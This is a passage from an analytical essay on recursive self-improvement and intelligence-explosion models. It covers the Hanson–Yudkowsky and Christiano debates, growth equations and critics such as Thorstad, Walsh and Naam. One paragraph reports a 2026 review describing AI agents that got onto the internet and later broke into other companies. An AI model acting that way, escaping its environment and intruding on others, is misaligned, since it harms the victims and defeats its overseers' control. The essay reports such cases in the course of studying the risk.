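Hanson had been criticizing the argument since 1996, when Yudkowsky based it on computers that double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for a doubling every two years of the researchers' subjective time. Hanson (1998) added in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that if twice as many people worked on computer hardware next year, he would not expect it to improve twice as fast. These objections don't rule out the loop, but they are strong reasons to doubt that research effort translates directly into progress.

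In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for several weeks on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. By then both expected very fast change eventually, but they disagreed mainly about whether a single project could leap ahead of the rest of the world or growth would spread across the economy.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and continues in private until it can dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically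 productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs would do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output gives it new resources or changes its structure. Engelbart's inventions made work easier, but unimproved human brains still had to do the inventing. Yudkowsky cited human brains as a case where a leap did happen, since they let humans take over the world from other animals. Hanson said he did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

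Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would determine whether one project got far ahead of the rest. This is more likely if success depends on a few crucial design choices, if early wins make later ones easier, and if rivals cannot copy the project's work. Hanson thought that the winners in farming and industry had gained a less lopsided advantage than those at the origin of life because information leaked more easily, and he saw this as a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists.

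So far, Hanson's picture fits the development of AI better. Zittrain told Harvard Gazette that many leaders of today's frontier AI companies believe they are close to recursive self-improvement. We would hardly expect that if a single small team had left the others behind. But the Engelbart example is a much weaker guide to what happens once AIs do the research. A company that can run a million copies of a competent AI researcher has its own large community of builders and users, which could find thousands of small insights without sharing them outside the company.

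### Christiano's gradual version

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, according to AISafety.info. He defines "slow" as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the Hanson debate as the prelude to Yudkowsky's later dispute with Christiano.

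He reasons that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, people will already be using AI that is merely very powerful. The chain-reaction model partly supports this. While k is below 1, each improvement by people leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If AI takes over research bit by bit and k rises gradually, progress should speed up a great deal before the loop can run without people.

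Yudkowsky replies that statements like Christiano's are often true but unhelpful. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. An ordinary step can also have extraordinary results. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and spaceships.

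The examples show that a technology can be nearly ready and still of little use. Current AI is different because it already does valuable work, including AI research. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest and people are less and less involved.

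An explosion that starts gradually may still leave little time. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, if nothing slowed the current trajectory. He thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion. If developers go as fast as they can, Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

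### How Yudkowsky's view has changed

Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading a sentence about the point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring Into The Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He then combined Vinge's event horizon with the intelligence explosion, but eleven years later he told other people to keep the two ideas separate.

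He also relied on Moore's law for dates, much as Kurzweil did. In the version of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky expected computers to match humans in about 2035 and called this very pessimistic. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a later version that gave 2021 as the date of the singularity itself.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI. This was his estimate of the deadline for building one before nanotechnology made possible a war that could destroy humanity, not the date he thought most likely. The plan also shows how much he once agreed with Hanson. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and wanted an open-source industry to build it. After he helped set up the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000, he added a note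 saying that a private research team might need fewer resources than he had thought, a possibility he defended in 2008.

Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, and says the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. His later claims are about what would happen under certain conditions, and most have no date.

| Claim | Date |
|---|---|
| Computers match humans (essay, as quoted in 1998) | About 2035 |
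| Singularity (essay, as quoted in 2005) | 2021 |
| Target for self-improving AI (*The Plan to Singularity*) | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| Self-improvement runs away if k exceeds 1 (2007 and 2013) | None |
| Superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it (2025 book) | None |

Yudkowsky has also changed his mind, according to AISafety.info, and now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce leaps large enough to make recursive self-improvement unnecessary. Human engineers could then take AI far beyond the human level while k was still below 1. This brings him closer to Kurzweil, whose account never required machines to redesign themselves, although Yudkowsky expects jumps and Kurzweil expects a smooth curve.

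The warning in Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies however superhuman AI comes about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book appeared. It describes agents that automated hours of programming, an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a nation-state, and agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and later broke into other companies. These systems are better evidence for Yudkowsky's newer view than for his original one, because AI companies built them, whereas the AI in the 2013 scenario made itself more capable.

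The 2021 date has passed without a singularity. That counts against the extrapolation behind the date but hardly affects the argument about k, which doesn't depend on when the loop closes.

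## When does a feedback loop run away, and when does it only grow fast?

A chain reaction with k above 1 keeps itself going, but if k and the time per round stay constant, it grows only exponentially. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, and the doubling time never got shorter. For growth to be faster than exponential, each gain in capability must also raise the percentage rate of growth. To reach infinity by a fixed date, growth must meet an even stricter condition.

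### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of how capable AI is, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. The constant k sets the pace and is unrelated to the k of a chain reaction. The power r represents the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises, and if r is above 1, the rate rises with A, even without extra help from people.

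Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 20 percent a year, so that k is 0.2.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 9 | 55 | none |

For r = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/10)², where t is the time in years, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 10. When A starts at 1, the general formula for this time is 1/(k(r − 1)), which gives 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 years here. Each doubling takes about 29 percent of the time left, so another always fits before the ten years are up.

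In this equation, any r above 1 leads to a singularity, but the closer r is to 1, the later it comes. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that if k is 1 and r is 1 + 1/n, the singularity comes at time n. With k at 0.2 and r at 1.01, it is 500 years away. After ten years, A would have grown 7.54-fold, compared with 7.39-fold for a pure exponential, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. So r can be above 1 and make almost no difference within a human lifetime.

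In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Some economists have rejected equations with r above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, since a model can describe growth well for a while and then stop applying. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity, which also contains singularities, and a curve of this kind fitted world population quite well until about 1970. Such an equation must stop applying by the date at which it reaches infinity.

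### Where r comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent work gets r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The power λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41 percent more progress. The power β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 percent for the same number of researchers. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, this rate keeps falling.

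AI changes this because better technology can then supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people. If C is the amount of computing that a company devotes to research, the AI labour force is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

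If C stays constant, δC^λ is also constant, and the equation has the same form as before, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 15 percent with each doubling. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 13 percent.

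In both examples AI does all the research and every generation improves on the last, but in the second example progress slows down. These conditions therefore don't guarantee an explosion, though I. J. Good thought they did.

Since A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if labour limits progress, but less so if a million AI researchers have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

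Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general test that can include such bottlenecks. They multiply the elasticities along the steps of each feedback loop and add the results. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. In the model above, efficiency affects further progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through AI labour, with an elasticity of λ, so the total is again 1 + λ − β. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even when human labour, computing and other outside inputs stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, a much narrower meaning than usual.

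The elasticities can change as AI improves. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster may make little difference once the work has to wait for experiments to finish, or for a person with better judgment to choose which ones to run. The total could be above 1 for a few years and then drop below it, producing a temporary burst of faster progress. It could also start low and rise as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is getting closer.

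Other feedback loops add to the total. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes discoveries in one field that help research in others, and economic output that pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The equations must stop describing the world before those six years are over, so the result is a better guide to how strongly the loops reinforce each other than to what would happen in year six.

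### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Moravec was surprised by how little it took to produce a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) begins with the assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. This gives Moore's law if people add knowledge at a steady pace, and a singularity if computers produce the knowledge. Moravec then decided that the assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones.

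If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But if knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. When people also contribute at a steady rate, knowledge, W, follows the equation dW/dt = 1 + W². Its solution is tan t, which becomes infinite at about t = 1.57. Moravec would have expected growth in this region to be moderate.

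Somewhere between the two there has to be a border, and powers of A are too coarse to show it clearly. Ord replaces kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for the whole climb, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (The function must also stay above zero, or A would get stuck on the way.)

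Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.22. For large n, the nth doubling takes about 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no finite total, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time. A is 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three and more than 10⁴⁴ after five. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity, which occurs after 1.44 years from the same starting value.

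Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network's value to each user grows roughly with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as the number of users times that logarithm. Ord suggests something similar for AI researchers, if each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil also found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. That is a good reason to expect any equation that reaches infinity in finite time to fail eventually, but it does not favour A log A over the other forms for describing the next twenty years.

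Kurzweil's 2001 equations avoid infinity only because they assume that spending on computing grows independently of knowledge. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this assumption. If better technology also made people richer and they spent some of that money on computing, knowledge would feed back into its own growth in a second way, and the model would have a singularity.

Ord at first treats A log A as little more than a curiosity, because slight duplication of work or a gradual shortage of new ideas would be enough to spoil it. He changes his mind once he accounts for how long the loop takes.

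### The time round the loop

AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, uses it to develop the next one, and benefits only when the next one is ready, so the generation time may be months or years. All the equations so far leave out this delay, because they assume that each small improvement in AI immediately speeds up research slightly.

Singular growth is impossible if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of rounds can take place by any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that A starts at 2 and an AI squares it every six months. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 4.3 billion after two and a half years. In the last of those rounds, A doubles 16 times, or about once every 11 days. The doubling time approaches zero, but A stays finite at every date. If A instead grew continuously at a rate proportional to A², it would become infinite in a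 finite time.

Ord proves that a feedback loop with distinct generations produces singular growth only if it meets two conditions. The generations must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Their gains must also add up to infinity. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other.

One of his examples shows that a loop without a singularity can have more worrying consequences than a loop with one. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes a number with 620 digits in just over two years, but the loop never has a singularity, because the total time its rounds take grows without limit. In the second loop, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about a hundred years, although halfway there it has added only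 about 69 to A.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, built the best-known model of a shrinking loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when the community of computer scientists has its original size, and halves faster in proportion as AIs enlarge it. Let c be the size of the community, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. With a as a constant:

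dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = ac, so dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Since c appears squared, the model has a singularity for any positive R. If a year's spending at the initial prices would buy as much capacity as all human computer scientists have, capacity becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He still thought 11 years would probably be enough for scientific capacity to grow a hundredfold. This would be like introducing relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and computers within one year.

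Ord reduces the model to Yudkowsky's 1996 series of doublings, which take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, for a total of 4 years. But designing, making and installing a new generation of chips must take some minimum time. The table shows how the speed of the AIs changes if each doubling takes at least one month, or at least six months.

| Time since AIs took over the research | No minimum | Minimum of 1 month | Minimum of 6 months |
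|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | none | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 years | none | 1.07 billion | 256 |

If each round takes at least one month, the singularity disappears. The growth rate rises as before for nearly four years, and then the AIs double their speed every month. Growth is then only exponential, but it is 4,096-fold a year. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, the AIs would reach only 8 times their starting speed after six years. Any minimum rules out infinite speed, but its length makes an enormous difference to how fast the AIs become.

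The calculation overstates the loop's growth because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and money to keep going.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, and developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. But rewriting the scaffold will probably soon stop helping if the model stays the same. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so the slow ones will tend to limit the whole process.

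### The choice of scale

The letter A has stood for speed, efficiency and capability in general, and the shape of the curve depends on which one is meant and how it is measured. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so calling AI progress "exponential" means little unless the scale is given.

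Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale than whether it is faster than exponential. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. But a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm grows more slowly than exponentially. Even so, almost nobody expects to see singular growth.

Some measures can reach infinity even when the system they describe improves at a steady rate. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 5 percent of its tasks, and its makers cut this by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per mistake is 20 at the start, then 25, 33, 50 and 100. After five years there are no mistakes, so the average is infinite, but the success rate has only gone from 95 to 100 percent. Ord describes this case using mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. He compares it to a black hole's event horizon, where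 the first equations had a singularity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates.

Ord thinks that one of the most popular measures of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. The research group METR estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the systems start to fail at it. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task at any length, but the system might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. A longer horizon also does not necessarily shorten the loop, because the horizon measures how long an AI can keep working rather than how fast it works.

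The same caution applies to computational efficiency, the A of the labour model. Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from training models on problems with answers that a computer can check. With unlimited computing, AI might solve all such problems and still be mediocre at those whose answers can't be scored automatically. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that the economy depends on. Narrow capabilities could run away while broad ones grew much as before. Kurzweil left the step from computing power to intelligence unexplained, and more elaborate equations do not explain it.

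### What an explosion might look like

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability, and numbers the resulting phases from 0 to 3. In phase 0, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over a growing share of the work and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Phase 2 begins when the loop reaches its minimum length. If each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In phase 3, growth slows as AI approaches the ceiling, which may come from physics or from the limits of the kind of AI that started the process.

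If this picture is right, a smooth exponential trend is not evidence against a later explosion, because phase 0 looks like that anyway. Kurzweil's method of extending the curve would fail exactly where Yudkowsky expects it to. But Yudkowsky's 1996 series describes only phase 1, and the table above shows how misleading it becomes a few months before the end.

Measurements taken during phase 1 would not show how far it will go. Suppose a company sees a measure of capability, A, grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year and reach roughly three trillion times its initial level after two, with no singularity at any date. But an economist who assumed that dA/dt = kA^r might conclude from the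 first three months that r is above 1 and calculate a date for the singularity.

The A log A equation can mislead in a similar way. Its elasticity is always above 1, so it always passes the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but it never produces a singularity. Someone who measured the elasticity when A was 10 would get 1.43 and, taking that for a constant power, would wrongly predict one. By the time A reached a million, the elasticity would have fallen to 1.07.

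Whether growth blows up depends on the whole future course of the curve, and slow growth now can become much faster later, or fast growth can slow down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore concludes that an elasticity above 1 is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and that one below 1 is only limited evidence against it. Ord would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how much shorter the loop could get. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, since a company can measure how long it takes to train a model far more easily than anyone can measure intelligence.

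A singularity in the strict mathematical sense is very unlikely, because it would require a loop that takes almost no time. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off even the weaker kind of explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. But AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new system.

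## Do the returns to research fall too quickly for a runaway?

When AI does its own research, progress speeds up only if λ, the benefit of extra researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Critics of the singularity think λ will not exceed β. Several groups have recently tried to measure both, and most of their estimated ranges include values where λ is greater than β and values where it is smaller.

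### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He denies that there is good reason to expect it to then improve itself fast enough, and for long enough, to leave people far behind. That would take a great deal of growth, since David Chalmers, for example, has in mind a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad warns that fast growth often does not last. In a 1960 model, world population became infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion.

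Thorstad doubts a runaway mainly because good ideas become harder to find over time. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

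The best reply to Thorstad is a comment under *Summary*, a post about his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the AIs' research output grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example of chips fits this pattern. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, their research output would have grown far more than the difficulty did. They could not, so this is no evidence that a runaway was possible in 1971. But it shows that ideas can get much harder to find, yet too slowly to prevent a runaway.

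Thorstad's next objection is about bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times faster. This limit is real, but a tenfold speed-up would be enormous, and the remaining share could shrink. If it fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model where better technology both gets more research out of each unit of computing and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that no one has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

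Thorstad also argues that better hardware has produced surprisingly small gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers' intelligence had grown by that much. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, which found that performance in each field rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow far faster than exponentially.

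Whether a graph of progress is a straight line depends on the scale, and chess ratings are already logarithmic. Still, AI has continued to follow the pattern Thorstad describes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score, and the data that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a model gains about 15 points when trained with ten times the computing power. But self-improvement depends on how much research a model with a given score can do, and a few points may separate a model that needs constant help from one that can finish the work on its own.

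### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person as a designer he thinks was relatively small, yet enough to let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. I. J. Good likewise infers a long series of improvements from a single one, and one example is not enough to justify that inference.

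Nick Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe plausible improvements: engineers could streamline a simulated human brain, train an AI on a bigger library, or give it more hardware. But he sees no reason to think these gains would continue for long enough. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might begin to improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these merely restate what Bostrom needs to prove.

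Bostrom also argues from history. If computers doubled in ability every 18 months under constant human effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier in proportion to the ability already reached. If the AI then supplies the effort, in proportion to its own ability, the speed of improvement rises with the square of ability, so r is 2 and growth is singular. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

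Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since chip makers needed 18 times as much research. This is correct but makes less difference than he suggests. Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit of improvement, and one doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each added transistor still took far less research. With the corrected figures, r falls from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's other, stronger objection is that Bostrom's figures describe hardware, and nobody has shown that intelligence doubled along with it.

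### Walsh's objections and Allen's brake

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway. He argued, among other things, that faster chips alone don't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to a forecast based only on hardware, but it has less force once an AI can do research, because a faster researcher gets more done. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Walsh's point may still hold for discoveries that require a better mind rather than more time.

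Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is only one level on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upward. The growth equation does not require a tipping point at that level. The loop accelerates when the combined feedback is strong enough, which could happen while AI is still worse than people at some tasks, or only when it is far better at all of them. AI since 2016 fits Walsh's doubts quite well. Models beat experts at some parts of research and fail at others, so it is hard to say when they reached human level.

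One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2016, deep learning (the method behind most modern AI) had greatly improved speech recognition, but people still had to make every improvement to the learning algorithms. Chalmers had assumed that a machine able to learn would soon help to improve learning itself, but Walsh saw no reason to expect this. His objection is now largely out of date. AI agents have since beaten the best known solutions to some optimization problems, and in one case did better than human researchers on a problem in AI safety. Improving fundamental learning methods may be harder than solving these problems, because checking whether a new method works at full scale takes much longer.

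Walsh also worries about diminishing returns. If an AI's first improvement adds 50 percent of its original intelligence, the next 25 percent, the next 12.5 percent and so on, it can improve itself forever and never quite double its intelligence. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total has no upper limit. Walsh's series therefore shows only that endless improvement can have a limit. AI has kept improving since he wrote, but this does not refute him, because developers have also increased the computing used for training four- to fivefold each year.

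Walsh borrows a related idea, the "complexity brake", from a 2011 article by Paul Allen and his co-author Greaves. They argued that progress slows as scientists learn more about a natural system, because they need more specialized knowledge to go further. In a passage reprinted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they say that Kurzweil's timetable would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the human brain. They also thought that building an equivalent of the brain from scratch was unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* objects that they give no measure of how fast either approach was progressing, so a reader cannot tell whether progress would be too slow to meet that date.

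Researchers built large language models without a detailed theory of the brain, but Allen's brake may still slow AI research, where it would act as a larger β. Part of the brake, though, comes from the limits of human memory, since no one can learn everything known in a mature field. Thorstad, who otherwise agrees with much of Allen's argument, concedes that machines are very good at handling large amounts of knowledge.

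### The argument from computational complexity

Some problems get disproportionately harder as they get bigger. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gives the example of simulating molecules. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work. If designing minds is like this, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole human team that built it could design a successor about 41 percent more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be only 19 percent, and the series would level off at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

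This ceiling depends both on N² and on Naam's assumption that each AI designs its successor from scratch, in the same time and with the same hardware. If each AI instead added to its predecessor's work, as programmers normally do, the ceiling would disappear. The table sets the human team's intelligence at 1.

| Generation of AI | Starting from nothing | Building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
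| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17.8 |

The right-hand column grows steadily, by nearly two units per generation, which is far short of an explosion. Naam's conclusion therefore still holds with this change, although there is no longer a ceiling. A runaway would require research effort to grow faster than the square of intelligence, for instance because smarter AIs also earned the money to buy more chips.

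There is little reason to think that designing an AI is an N² problem, or any other particular kind. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that theorems about complexity usually concern perfect solutions to the worst cases. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and come within 0.05 percent of the best route for 1.9 million. Two solvers can also face the same theoretical barrier and differ enormously in speed, and an AI can use more hardware. Walsh, who also makes the complexity argument, accepts that approximate methods often work but expects limits on how good they can get.

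Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, even though both games are computationally hard in their general forms. Naam also cited protein folding as a problem that remained hard despite trillions of times more computing power, but he wrote before AlphaFold's success. These successes show that complexity theory is a poor guide to which problems AI can handle in practice, but not that improving AI is easy.

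Naam's more direct evidence is Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which helped design the next ones, but the time per doubling stayed roughly the same. This shows that a feedback loop can operate for decades without running away. But Intel's processors, like Engelbart's tools, could not replace the engineers, so Intel is weak evidence about a loop in which the product does the engineering.

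### Estimating the returns from data

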